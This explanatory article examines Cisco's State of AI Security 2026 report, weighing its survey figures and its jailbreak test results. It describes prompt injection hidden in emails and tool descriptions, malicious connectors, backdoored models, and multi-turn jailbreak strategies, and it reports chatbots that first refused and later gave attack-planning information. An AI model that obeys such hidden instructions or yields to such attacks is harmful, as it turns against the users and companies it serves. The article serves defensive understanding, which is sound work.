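# Cisco's State of AI Security 2026 report and the evidence behind its warnings

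## What Cisco published, and the terms needed to read it

*The State of AI Security 2026* is a report by Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment and security software, on attacks against artificial intelligence systems and attacks that use them. It was published in February 2026 as the second in an annual series. In the previous few years, companies had begun to connect language models to their email, databases and source code and to let the models act there. Cisco set out to describe what attackers could do with these connections and what they had already done. Its evidence includes a survey, laboratory tests, scans of public repositories, staged demonstrations, reports of real intrusions, a comparison of government policies and a number of forecasts. Results from such different sources can seem more alike than they are when they are listed together as percentages.

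### Authors, date and contents

In its announcement, Cisco credits Amy Chang, Tiffany Saade, Emile Antone and the company's wider AI research team. According to her Cisco author page, Chang heads AI threat intelligence and security research at the company and previously worked at the bank JPMorgan Chase, on the staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and in the US Navy. The notice for an April webinar, Cisco's *Unpacking the State of AI Security in 2026* (2026), lists Antone as senior product marketing manager for AI Defense, the product line that Cisco sells to companies deploying AI.

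Cisco most likely released the report on Thursday, February 19, 2026, though the trade press disagrees about the weekday. Channel Dive wrote that Cisco published it on a Thursday, and IT Brew's *AI risks are getting more sophisticated* appeared on February 19. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cisco Warns of ‘Connective Tissue’ Risks in State of AI Security 2026* gives the day as Tuesday. That cannot be Tuesday, February 24, because TechCentral.ie had reprinted a news story about the report, *The AI world’s ‘connective tissue’ is woefully insecure, Cisco warns* (2026), by February 20. It could be Tuesday, February 17 only if Channel Dive had the day wrong.

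Chang said in an interview at the Cisco Live conference, TFiR's *How to Secure AI Agents, MCP Servers, and LLM Supply Chains*, that the team wrote the report in December and that much had changed in the six months since. Most of what it describes therefore dates from 2025 or before. Readers can download the report from Cisco's page *The State of AI Security Report 2026* (2026) after filling in a form. Cisco says it would like to use the details they enter for offers and promotions.

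The report has three parts. The part on threats covers attacks that manipulate models through their inputs, weaknesses in components that companies get from others, and AI agents as both targets and tools for attackers. The part on policy compares the United States, the European Union and China, all of which, in Cisco's reading, turned toward innovation and investment in 2025. The last part presents Cisco's own research, chiefly four open-source tools and a set of tests on freely downloadable models. One of the tools generates malicious model files, and the other three scan the connectors, agent-to-agent links and add-on packages described below.

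### The three warnings

Cisco describes the AI supply chain as fragile, meaning the models, datasets, libraries, connectors and skills from other parties that go into an AI system. In a passage quoted by IT Brew, Cisco wrote that most sites that host models "provide no cryptographic assurance of who trained a model", or of whether anyone has altered it since publication. State of AI Security 2026 also forecasts a possible "SolarWinds of AI", a phrase SecurityInfoWatch picked up. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers sabotaged a widely used IT management platform and through it reached its customers. In the AI version, according to TechCentral.ie, thieves might steal a signing key for a platform such as Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and use it to distribute malicious model updates.

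Cisco's second warning concerns prompt injection, which is text that makes an AI application follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. Cisco concluded that these attacks grew more sophisticated during 2025 and that newer models, though more capable, were still vulnerable, especially to attacks carried out in several steps.

The third is about agents. An AI agent is a system in which a model plans and takes actions through tools, with little human involvement at each step. According to Channel Dive, Cisco described the dominant AI risk as the growing ability of AI tools to run processes, read databases and push code on people's behalf, and advised companies not to give AI "unsupervised control over critical business functions". Cisco was especially worried about the standards that link agents to tools and to each other. It wrote that this "connective tissue" had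 created "a vast and often unmonitored attack surface". An attack surface is all the points where an intruder can try to get in.

These warnings overlap. A tool that an agent uses is usually a third-party component, so a single malicious tool is evidence for both the supply-chain warning and the agent warning. Chang, the lead author, also treated the two as overlapping, telling TFiR that the supply chain runs from the choice of a model to the agents a company deploys.

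### What changed since the first edition

The 2025 edition had the same three-part structure. According to Security MEA's *Cisco Introduces 2025 State of AI Security Report* (2025), it examined prompt injection, the poisoning of training data, the extraction of data from models, and criminals' use of AI for social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). Its research section covered automated jailbreaking of models, including the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1; the loss of safety training when companies train a model further on their own data; and two studies on poisoning public datasets and recovering training data. Much of this was laboratory work. Agents appeared mainly in the outlook for the year ahead, as a technology that seemed ripe for exploitation. The readiness figures covered AI in general. The Deep Edge Podcast's *Securing the AI Frontier* reports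 that 72% of enterprises were running AI in production and 13% felt prepared to secure it.

A year later Cisco wrote that weaknesses once confined to the research lab had materialized, and pointed to reports from the second half of 2025 of compromised AI systems and of malicious campaigns that used AI. In one case from the report, somebody published a software package that looked like a connector between AI agents and the email service Postmark, but secretly sent the attacker a copy of every message an agent sent. This working attack on real users proves that malicious connectors exist outside the lab, though a single package doesn't show how common they are.

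### An office agent and the ways into it

An imaginary company can illustrate the remaining terms. It uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads a shared inbox, looks up each order in the accounts database, writes back to the supplier when something does not match, and files the invoices that do match. Employees can also type requests to it in a chat window.

The language model at the center takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software around it does the rest. For each task, this software combines the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, descriptions of the available tools and the email into one long text for the model. When the model's answer contains a request to use a tool, such as a search for an order number, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished.

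The company's tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that provides the tools, and this company runs two, one for mail and one for the accounts database. It has also installed an agent skill, a reusable package of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do. This one adds a procedure for matching invoices to orders. *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* (Chang, 2026) distinguishes MCP, which governs how an agent calls a tool, from skills, which can alter the agent's instructions, logic and outputs over a long period.

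The company downloaded the model from Hugging Face and runs it on its own machines. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The alternative was a closed model, which outsiders can use only through its developer's service, so every invoice would have passed through another firm's computers. Chang told TFiR that each company's risk managers have to decide whether to accept that.

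Many of the attacks depend on the model receiving all its text through one channel. Chang contrasts this with network equipment, where separate layers move the data, decide the routes and hold the configuration, each with its own access. In an AI system, a single prompt reaches all three. The company's instructions and a stranger's email are part of the same text, and the model has only its training to distinguish which to follow.

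A **jailbreak** is a chat input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a dishonest employee might want help writing a message to defraud a supplier. If the model refuses a plain request, the employee could present it as part of a story. IT Brew says one threat researcher used this disguise successfully on several models. A single-turn attack uses one message, while a multi-turn attack uses several and adapts to the model's replies. The employee might start with harmless questions about how suppliers word their letters and gradually move toward the fraud, so that no single message looks alarming. Testers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted attacks that count as successful. Each test has its own rule for what counts, so two rates are comparable only if the tests use comparable rules.

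**Indirect prompt injection** is prompt injection hidden in material the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool description. The attacker needs no account at the company. For example, an outsider could email an ordinary-looking invoice that also contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to send recent correspondence to another address. A clerk would see only the invoice, but the software passes all the text to the model, which may treat the hidden instruction as part of its task. Chang gave TFiR a similar example, an agent that looks for a restaurant and lands on a web page with text invisible to people.

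Jailbreaks and prompt injections work differently, although writers often mention them together and a single attack can combine them. A jailbreak overcomes the developer's training. The hidden sentence in the invoice doesn't have to, because forwarding mail is a normal part of an office agent's work and no developer would train a model to refuse it. The action is harmful because of who asked for it. A model could therefore become much better at refusing dangerous requests and remain just as easy to hijack. The stakes also differ. In Chang's slides, attacks on a model alone make it "say" something, while attacks on applications and agents make them "do" something, with whatever permissions the user has granted.

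**Malicious connector.** The third way in is the mail server program that the company installed to give its agent access to email. The connector's author can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads along with everything else. This is a form of indirect prompt injection that security researchers call tool poisoning. Chang's example is a code-search tool whose description contains instructions to read secret login keys and send them to an outside server. The connector's own code can also be malicious, as with the fake Postmark package. The model calls the tool to send a reply to a supplier, and the tool sends it but also sends a copy to the attacker. Nobody has deceived the model, so a check on its inputs and outputs would find nothing wrong. For this reason Cisco's scanner compares what a tool's code does with the tool's description. The comparison holds only for the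 version examined, and Chang also lists the "rug pull", in which a connector changes for the worse after users have come to trust it.

**Poisoned model.** A poisoned model is already compromised when the company downloads it. In the simplest case, the file contains ordinary malicious code. Some model file formats, including Python's pickle, can hold code that runs as soon as someone loads the file, so an attacker can take over the machine before the model produces any output. A subtler attack hides the harmful behavior in the model's parameters. Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data or stored memory to change its behavior. It can create a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a backdoored model could process invoices correctly for months and then approve any invoice that contains a certain odd phrase.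 Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal this because the testers don't know the phrase.

To defend against poisoned models, Cisco stresses provenance, a verifiable record of who made a model, what it was made from, and how it was later changed. Such records are scarce. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains that anyone can falsify the documentation on an open repository, and that a model described there as trained from scratch may be a modified copy of another. Legitimate changes also make a model's history harder to trace. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* notes that developers routinely convert models between formats, compress them, merge them and train them further, and that subtle tampering can survive all of this. Chang still argues for keeping records because, if a shop's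 customer-service bot suddenly starts producing program code, its owners cannot find the cause without knowing what went into the model.

The company can add a guardrail, which is a filter or monitor outside the model that checks the model's inputs, outputs or actions. It might block any email to an address that is not on the supplier list. That would keep the hidden sentence in the invoice from causing a leak, provided the agent has no other way to send data out. Such rules are hard to write in general because the same action, such as Chang's example of deleting an entire directory, can be right for one user and disastrous for another.

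An attack can also spread from one agent to another. Suppose the invoice agent passes approved invoices to a payments agent through the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), a standard that agents use to describe themselves and pass tasks to one another. The payments agent reads what it receives, so an instruction hidden in an email to the invoice agent can reach an agent with access to the company's bank account. Help Net Security summarizes a similar scenario from the report, in which a compromised research agent plants hidden instructions in its output and a financial agent then makes unintended trades. If the payments agent does not check the sender's identity, an attacker might also pose as the invoice agent without using an email at all.

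### The best-known figures

A few numbers from the report have spread much more widely than the rest of it, through Cisco's own announcements and through summaries such as those in Help Net Security and Morris's *Security in 2026*. They are percentages of different things. The 83% is a share of organizations, the 92% a share of attempted attacks on one model, and the 80 to 90% a share of the work in a single hacking operation.

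| Figure | What it refers to | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 83% and 29% | Organizations that planned to deploy agents, and organizations that felt ready to do so securely | Survey |
| 92% | Highest success rate of multi-turn attacks in tests of eight open-weight models | Controlled test |
| 250 documents | Amount of poisoned training material that sufficed to plant a backdoor | Controlled experiment |
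| Over a quarter | Agent skills with at least one vulnerability, among more than 30,000 | Repository scan |
| 80 to 90% | Part of an attack that a China-linked group reportedly automated with an AI coding assistant | Incident report |

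## The survey: how many organizations plan to use agents and how many feel ready

In the announcement of its 2026 report, Cisco wrote that 83% of the organizations it surveyed "had planned to deploy agentic AI capabilities into their business functions", while 29% felt "truly ready to leverage these technologies securely". Both figures come from business leaders' answers about their plans and confidence. Cisco dated this gap to the start of 2025 and did not name the survey.

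### The likely source

The 83% almost certainly comes from the AI Readiness Index, Cisco's yearly survey of how prepared companies are to use AI. Cisco's *The Most AI-ready Companies Outpace Peers in the Race to Value* (2025), the press release for the third edition, gives the same figure for organizations that plan to deploy AI agents. A web summary, Cisco's *Realizing the Value of AI* (2025), adds that they planned to do so within the next year.

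The 29% is harder to trace. Two results in the Index have that value, and neither is about securing agents. According to the web summary, 29% of companies were fully equipped to detect or prevent threats specific to AI, and according to the press release, 29% integrated AI into their security and identity systems. Cisco's later wording is much closer to another result in the press release, that 31% of companies were fully equipped to control and secure AI agents. The web summary apparently refers to the same result when it says "just a third" of companies feel able to secure agents.

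Regional results suggest that the questions about threats and about agents were separate. Cisco's *Readiness leads to value* (2025), an infographic on Asia Pacific, Japan and Greater China, reports that 28% of companies were fully equipped against AI-specific threats and a quarter felt able to secure agents. Worldwide, the figure for agents was higher than the figure for threats.

Cisco probably took the 29% from the question about AI-specific threats and reworded the answer, though it may have used an answer that appears in neither summary. If it did reword the answer, the well-known gap is between plans to use agents and readiness for AI threats in general. The agent question would give a similar gap, since its figure is 31%. The dates don't quite fit either, because Cisco announced these results in October 2025, and plans for the following year would normally run into 2026.

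The 2025 edition's finding that 13% of enterprises felt prepared to secure AI may have a similar origin. In each of the past three years, the Index has put about 13% of companies in its top class, which Cisco calls Pacesetters. That class depends on a company's strategy, infrastructure, data, governance, talent and culture, so it measures far more than security.

### Who answered, and what counted as ready

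The Index surveyed about 8,000 senior IT and business leaders responsible for AI strategy at organizations with more than 500 employees, across 30 markets and 26 industries. Cisco's *AI Readiness Index Methodology* explains that an independent research firm ran the survey double-blind, so respondents did not know that Cisco had commissioned it, and Cisco does not know who took part. This removes one reason for respondents to please a security vendor, but Cisco still chose which questions to ask and which answers to publicize. The methodology page does not give the wording of the questions or the dates of the interviews.

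The choice of respondents probably raised the 83%, because a company that has put someone in charge of AI strategy is more likely than most to want agents, and the sample includes no small firms. The survey also counted very different products as agents. Around 40% of companies already had agents for software engineering, 46% planned to add personal productivity agents within a year, and 31% planned industrial and robotics agents in two to three years. Many companies that "planned to deploy agents" were therefore already using some.

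The readiness answers depend heavily on the word "fully". The 31% presumably excludes leaders who thought their companies were mostly equipped to secure their agents, as well as those whose companies had done nothing. Help Net Security's *Everyone wants AI, but few are ready to defend it* reports some more concrete answers from the Index. Many organizations had not decided how to control or monitor their agents, and most had no plan for human oversight once agents took over parts of the business.

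### How the meaning changed in the retelling

Cisco wrote that organizations "felt" ready. Morris's summary changed this slightly to "reported being ready", but Help Net Security wrote that 29% said they were prepared "to secure those deployments", which readers could easily take to mean 29% of the companies that planned agents instead of 29% of all companies. SecurityInfoWatch added a date, writing that the 83% had planned to deploy agents in 2025. Cisco used the present tense in its notice for the April 2026 webinar, writing that 83% "plan" to deploy agents and 29% "believe they're prepared". If the figures come from the Index, they were at least six months old by then.

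Smaller websites went further. The headline *83% of Companies Plan to Deploy AI Agents. 29% Can Secure Them* (2026) presented the 29% that felt ready to secure agents as able to do so. Claw Times wrote that the gap represents thousands of organizations running agents in production without adequate controls, although the 83% had only said they planned to deploy agents.

Articles about the report also cite figures from other sources. Intelligibberish's *The Agentic AI Security Crisis* (2026) introduces the Cisco report by saying that 88% of organizations had confirmed or suspected security incidents involving agents in the past year. That figure does not appear in Cisco's announcement. Neither does the finding that 48% of cybersecurity professionals consider agentic AI the top attack vector for 2026, which *83% of Companies Plan to Deploy AI Agents. 29% Can Secure Them* credits to a separate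 poll by the trade publication Dark Reading.

### What the 54-point gap measures

The figure that matters is the share of companies that planned to deploy agents but did not feel ready to secure them. Calculating it requires knowing how many of the 83 percent that planned to deploy agents also felt ready, which Cisco's announcement does not include. Several writers instead subtract the 29 percent that felt ready from the 83 percent and treat the resulting 54 percent as the share of companies heading for trouble.

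Suppose both percentages are shares of the same companies. The overlap, meaning companies that planned agents and also felt ready, cannot be larger than 29%, because only 29% felt ready. It cannot be smaller than 12%, because 83% and 29% add up to 112% and the extra 12% must belong to both groups. Taking each overlap away from the 83% gives the limits:

- With the largest overlap, 83% − 29% = 54% of all companies planned agents without feeling ready.
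- With the smallest overlap, 83% − 12% = 71% did.

The commonly cited gap is therefore the lowest value consistent with the figures. As a share of the companies that planned to use agents, the range is 65% to 86%.

The share of companies that plan to deploy agents but don't feel ready to secure them is probably near the bottom of the 54% to 71% range. If planning and readiness were unrelated, 71% of the planners would not feel ready, which is 59% of all companies. The result is the same if Help Net Security's wording is right and the 29% is a share of the planners. In the Index, however, planning and readiness tend to go together. Among Pacesetters, 96% planned to deploy agents and 75% were fully equipped to secure them, both well above average. This makes a large overlap between the two groups more likely and suggests a figure between 54% and 59%. Using the Index's 31% for agent security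 instead of the 29% would move the limits of the range to 52% and 69%.

### Confidence and actual protection

These answers are good evidence that most large companies with AI plans did not consider themselves fully prepared. This lack of confidence matters because the people responsible for AI help decide budgets and timetables. The answers do not show how exposed the companies were or how many were attacked.

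Companies can misjudge their readiness in either direction. The head of IT at the imaginary company with the invoice agent might feel ready because the company filters its email for viruses, without knowing that such a filter lets hidden instructions through. A better-informed head of IT at another firm might feel unready because she understands the problem, and might have limited her agent's access for that reason. A survey would count only the first company as ready.

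A company can also have good reasons for not being ready yet. Chang told Help Net Security that measures of readiness should match how far an organization has got with AI, and that a firm still connecting its first language models doesn't need systems that trace what agents do. Not being ready puts a company at risk only if it deploys agents anyway.

The wording of the question also has a large effect. In a different survey, the Cybersecurity Readiness Index, Cisco (2025) found that 45% of respondents felt their organization had the resources and expertise for comprehensive AI security assessments. That is about one and a half times the 29%, which came from the same company in the same year. In the Index survey, 86% also reported AI-related security incidents in the previous twelve months. Such counts include only the incidents that organizations noticed and were willing to report, as the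 security consultancy NCC Group points out about a British survey.

### Later surveys

Cisco returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Relentless Defense* (2026), a survey of 8,000 security practitioners. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey released a month later by Splunk, a Cisco subsidiary whose software monitors computer systems. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* is the most useful comparison from a body that sells no security products.

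| Survey | Respondents | Answer closest to readiness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, AI Readiness Index, October 2025 | 8,000 leaders responsible for AI strategy | Fully equipped to control and secure agents | 31% |
| Cisco, Relentless Defense, September 2026 | 8,000 security practitioners | Confident of detecting a compromised agent | 77% of the best defenders, 51% of the others |
| Palmer, on Splunk, October 2026 | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff | No clear ownership of AI monitoring | 38% |
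| UK government, 2025/2026 | UK businesses and charities | Practices in place to manage AI's cyber risks | 24% of businesses that use, are adopting or are considering AI |

In Relentless Defense, Cisco scored each organization on how much it protects, how fast it can respond and how little its own structure gets in the way. The top group, the "Relentless Defenders", makes up 8% of the sample. Averaged across this group and the rest, weighted by size, about 53% were confident of detecting a compromised agent. Comparing this with the 31% from a year earlier doesn't show an improvement, because the earlier survey asked AI strategists whether they were fully equipped to control and secure agents, while the later one asked security staff whether they would notice that something had gone wrong, which is only one part of that job.

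In the same survey, more organizations had governance over agents than had deployed them extensively, so the gap between adoption and security disappears on this measure. Among the Relentless Defenders, 86% had governance and 65% had deployed agents extensively. Among everyone else, the figures were 37% and 30%. The 2025 comparison set plans of any size against full readiness, while this one sets extensive use against governance that may be quite basic. Cisco's finding that the best defenders are also the most confident needs some caution too, because respondents supplied both the answers behind the score and the statements about confidence. People who take a favorable view of their own organization would tend to score well on both.

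The Philippine results show that confidence is a poor guide to incidents. Gadgets Magazine's *ONLY 59% OF PH ORGANIZATIONS ARE CONFIDENT THEY CAN DETECT AND RESPOND* (2026) reports that 59% of organizations there were very confident they could detect and respond to a compromised agent, and that 93% had suffered a cyber incident that disrupted their business in the past year. If both percentages are for the same organizations, at least 52% were very confident and had also had such an incident. The incidents may not have involved agents, and some organizations may have become more confident because they learned from an incident.

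According to Palmer, 38% of Splunk's respondents said their organization had not clearly defined who owns AI monitoring, and 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was in charge of it. Eighty-five percent considered it important to be able to see when an AI system makes things up, and 58% said their organization could monitor for this effectively, but these two figures concern reliability more than attacks.

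By contrast, nearly all of the 650 chief information security officers in a Splunk survey said they were now responsible for governing AI and managing its risks, according to Cisco's *Agentic AI Takes Center Stage in CISOs' Path to Digital Resilience* (2026). Both results can be true, because an executive may be formally responsible for AI while the engineers still don't know who should be watching a particular agent. The difference shows that the choice of respondents can affect a survey's results as much as its date.

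The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports on another Cisco survey, of 3,472 technology leaders in March and April 2026. Of those surveyed, 71% expected threats from AI to develop faster than existing security controls, and nearly 70% saw a growing number of blind spots on their networks. The 71% figure is a forecast, so it is weak evidence of how prepared the respondents themselves were.

None of these surveys repeats the 2025 question with a similar group, so they cannot show whether readiness has risen or fallen. They all indicate that many organizations have gaps in how they oversee AI, but this is weaker evidence than it would be from independent surveys because they all come from Cisco, which sells products to close those gaps.

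The British survey has no such interest behind it, and it asked about practices rather than feelings. The testing company Intertek reports that 31% of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that 24% of this group had practices or processes to manage its cyber risks. Because the second figure is a share of the first group, we can calculate that about 24% of all UK businesses (76% of 31%) were in this group but had no such practices. Some of them were only considering AI and had little to secure yet. The survey includes small firms and covers all kinds of AI, so it does not directly test the 83% or the 29%, but it supports the broader claim that many organizations take up AI before they have arrangements to secure it.

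The UK government also asked about ordinary security measures. Several of these matter for agents because an agent has whatever access its user gives it. About 73% of businesses restricted administrator rights, and 47% used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

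## Controlled tests: attacks spread over a conversation

Cisco's 92% figure is the success rate of multi-turn attacks on one model, Mistral Large-2. It comes from a controlled test, unlike the readiness figures, which depend on what managers believed about their own companies. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, in which researchers attacked eight open-weight models in the same ways and counted how often the attacks worked. The paper found that models which refuse a harmful request in a single message often comply when the attacker continues the conversation. In May 2026 Cisco extended the test to closed models, with much more mixed results.

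### The test of eight open-weight models

Chang and colleagues used AI Validation, a Cisco product for automated testing. For the single-turn tests, they drew 1,024 prompts at random from a private Cisco database and sent each one to every model with no follow-up. The prompts covered many kinds of harm and many kinds of disguise, so some groups were small. Each model received 65 prompts related to malicious code, and only 21 that wrapped a request in several layers of disguise, so one more success in that group raises the success rate by almost five percentage points.

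The multi-turn part started from 96 malicious aims, such as stealing data or spreading misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, played the attacker. It read each answer and adapted its next message, for an average of five to ten turns, and it pursued each aim with five strategies:

- Crescendo begins with harmless questions and moves toward the forbidden subject in small steps.
- Information decomposition and reassembly splits a request into parts that look innocent separately and combines the answers at the end.
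- Role-play gives the model a character to speak as.
- Contextual ambiguity keeps the purpose of the request vague or misleading.
- Refusal reframe answers each refusal by presenting the request in a different light.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each attack had succeeded. An attack failed if the tested model refused or turned the request into something harmless. It succeeded if the tested model produced harmful content, revealed information it should have kept private, or ignored a restriction meant to prevent misuse.

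| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 70.8 | 4.2 |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 70.3 | 5.2 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 73.5 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 61.6 | 4.4 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 47.9 | 8.5 |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 40.9 | 6.5 |
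| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 33.3 | 6.2 |
| Google Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 10.5 | 1.7 |
| Mean | 13.11% | 64.21% | 51.1 | 4.9 |

Chang and colleagues summarize these results as a "2x to 10x" increase, a figure Cisco and the press have often repeated. The ratios run from 1.7 to 8.5. They are a poor way to rank models, because a high single-turn rate lowers a model's ratio. Mistral Large-2, for example, has the worst rate in both columns but one of the lowest ratios.

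The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time only against Mistral Large-2, and less than 55% of the time against half of the models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models* nevertheless reported success rates above 90% "against most tested defenses". The phrase probably comes from Chang and colleagues' description of a different study, by Milad Nasr and others, in which adaptive attacks beat most of 12 defenses more than 90% of the time.

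Mistral Large-2 is also unusual. It dates from July 2024, and Mistral stated at the time that it "does not have any moderation mechanisms". The 92.78% is a serious concern for a company that deploys the model without adding any. The mean of 64.21% is more informative about open-weight models as a group, although their results span 67 points.

### How many conversations there were

According to Chang and colleagues, the team held 499 conversations "across all models". Read literally, that is about 62 per model, but it could also mean that each model went through 499. The choice affects how precise the rates are. The usual 95% margin for a rate *p* measured on *n* attempts is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Mistral Large-2, with *p* = 0.9278, it comes to:

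- ±2.3 points with 499 conversations
- ±6.4 points with 62 conversations

The total was almost certainly more than 499 conversations. Trying five strategies for each of 96 aims would take 480 conversations with a single model, which is close to 499. Dividing 499 among eight models would leave about 62 each, too few to cover every aim even once. The success rates also imply a larger total. If each rate is the number of successful conversations divided by the number held, Mistral Large-2 must have had at least 97, because no smaller number can produce 92.78%. The same calculation for all eight models gives a minimum of 833 conversations in total. Only an unusual scoring method, such as marking each conversation several times, could reconcile these rates with 499 conversations overall.

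So ±2.3 points is the better estimate, though it is probably a little too narrow, because the five conversations with the same aim are not independent trials. A model that helps with an aim under one strategy is likely to help under another. If all five always ended the same way, there would be only 96 independent trials and the margin would be ±5.2 points.

The order of some neighboring models is uncertain. Phi-4 and GLM-4.5-Air are 5.8 points apart, and chance could produce a gap of up to about 6.2 points. The 25-point gap between DeepSeek v3.1 and Phi-4 is too large to be due to chance.

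### What an automated judge can get wrong

These margins don't account for scoring errors. Chang and colleagues warn in a disclaimer that their judge may have produced false positives and false negatives, and that repeating the test might give different results. They do not report how often a person agreed with the judge.

A language model acting as judge can easily judge a response by its tone instead of its content. A model under attack may agree cheerfully and then give a vague, wrong or useless answer, and a judge that mostly looks for refusals would count the attack as successful. Role-play makes judging harder, because a story about a crime can sound alarming but contain nothing a criminal could use. The judge can also miss a successful attack when the attacker collects information in pieces over eight turns, because it may not connect the pieces.

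Chang and colleagues argue that using GPT-3.5 Turbo in both roles made the assessment objective. It made the assessment uniform, but the model's errors in interpreting a response affect both the attack and the score. For example, if it classifies broken malicious code as working, it will neither prompt for a better version nor mark the code as a failure.

If conversation gave the attacker no advantage, the true multi-turn rate would be 13.11%, the same as the single-turn mean. To report 64.21%, the judge would then have had to count about 59% of all failed conversations as successes. If it wrongly counted 30% of them, the true rate would still be about 49%. Errors of that size could change the order of the models and inflate the headline figures by many points, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the single-turn and multi-turn rates.

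OpenAI's own jailbreak tests provide one partial check from outside Cisco. GPT-OSS-20b refused between 96.0% and 98.2% of the time, so it failed 1.8% to 4.0% of the time. Cisco's single-turn failure rate for the same model is 6.35%. Chang and colleagues call the results roughly consistent, although Cisco's rate is at least one and a half times OpenAI's.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for the US Congress, ran four covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four chatbots first refused and later gave information that the office, rather than a model, judged viable for planning attacks. The results match the pattern Cisco describes and come from chatbots that the public uses, but four tests are far too few to estimate a rate.

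A deeper problem is that Cisco counts an attack as successful when the model violates its "intended safety guardrails or policies", and what developers intend differs widely. The 102 kinds of threat Cisco tested also vary widely in seriousness, from biased statements to malicious code, but the ASR gives each success the same weight.

### The test of 15 closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) applied the same approach to 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts (30,090 in total) and about 466 multi-turn attacks (6,986 in total). The paper groups the multi-turn attacks into 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model, with nearly five attacks in each. This looks very much like the earlier design of 96 aims and five strategies, which is one more reason to think that the 499 conversations of 2025 were per model.

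| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% | +12.6 |
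| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.2 |

The other five models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and two small versions of GPT-5.4. Their multi-turn rates ranged from 12.18% to 13.53%. With about 466 attacks per model, the margin of error is roughly three percentage points, so these differences are too small to rank the five models.

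Amazon's three Nova models were much easier to attack with one message than with several. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest success rate for multi-turn attacks of all 15 models, although about a third of the single prompts got through. The longer conversation can't explain this difference, because an attacker with several messages can do everything an attacker with one message can.

The likely reason is that the two halves of the test contain different requests. Cisco's researchers included some prompts already known to have a high success rate. The most effective prompts in the single-turn part used forms of impersonation, which worked 37.50% of the time across all models. Amazon's models may have been weak against such known prompts, while the multi-turn attacker used other methods for other aims.

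For every model in both studies, the gap between the two rates combines the effect of conversation with that of using a different set of requests. To isolate the effect of conversation, Cisco would have to try each of the 96 aims once in a single message and then pursue the same aim over several turns.

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast can either reason in writing before it answers or respond directly. With reasoning on, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, and the single-turn rate fell by about ten points. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because, according to Conley and Chang, the model and the test were the same in both modes. A company that turns reasoning off to save time or money could therefore double the success rate of multi-turn attacks against it. Conley and Chang want developers to publish how such settings affect safety. However, they tested only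 one model in both modes, so the drop may be smaller or absent in others.

### Whether the closed models "collapsed"

The May study is subtitled *How Frontier Closed Models Collapse Under Iterative Pressure*. Help Net Security used the same verb in its headline, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, and SiliconANGLE gave the strongest reading of the results in *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). "Collapse" fits two of the 15 entries, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, where most of the attacks succeeded. Eight of the 15 had multi-turn attack success rates of 16.20% or lower, and three models improved.

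The word is easier to justify in relative terms. GPT-5.4 was nine times as likely to fail in a multi-turn attack as on a single prompt, and Claude Opus 4.5 was five times as likely. Anyone who chose GPT-5.4 for its 2.74% failure rate on single prompts would have been badly misled about how it behaves with a persistent attacker. Conley and Chang are right that a single-turn score can't replace a multi-turn test, and the Amazon results support them as much as the Google results do.

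Chang went further, telling Help Net Security that single-turn scores show how a model performs "in scenarios that attackers don't use". Her own data are a reason to doubt this, because single prompts worked about twice as often as conversations against Nova Micro, and nothing prevents an attacker from trying both.

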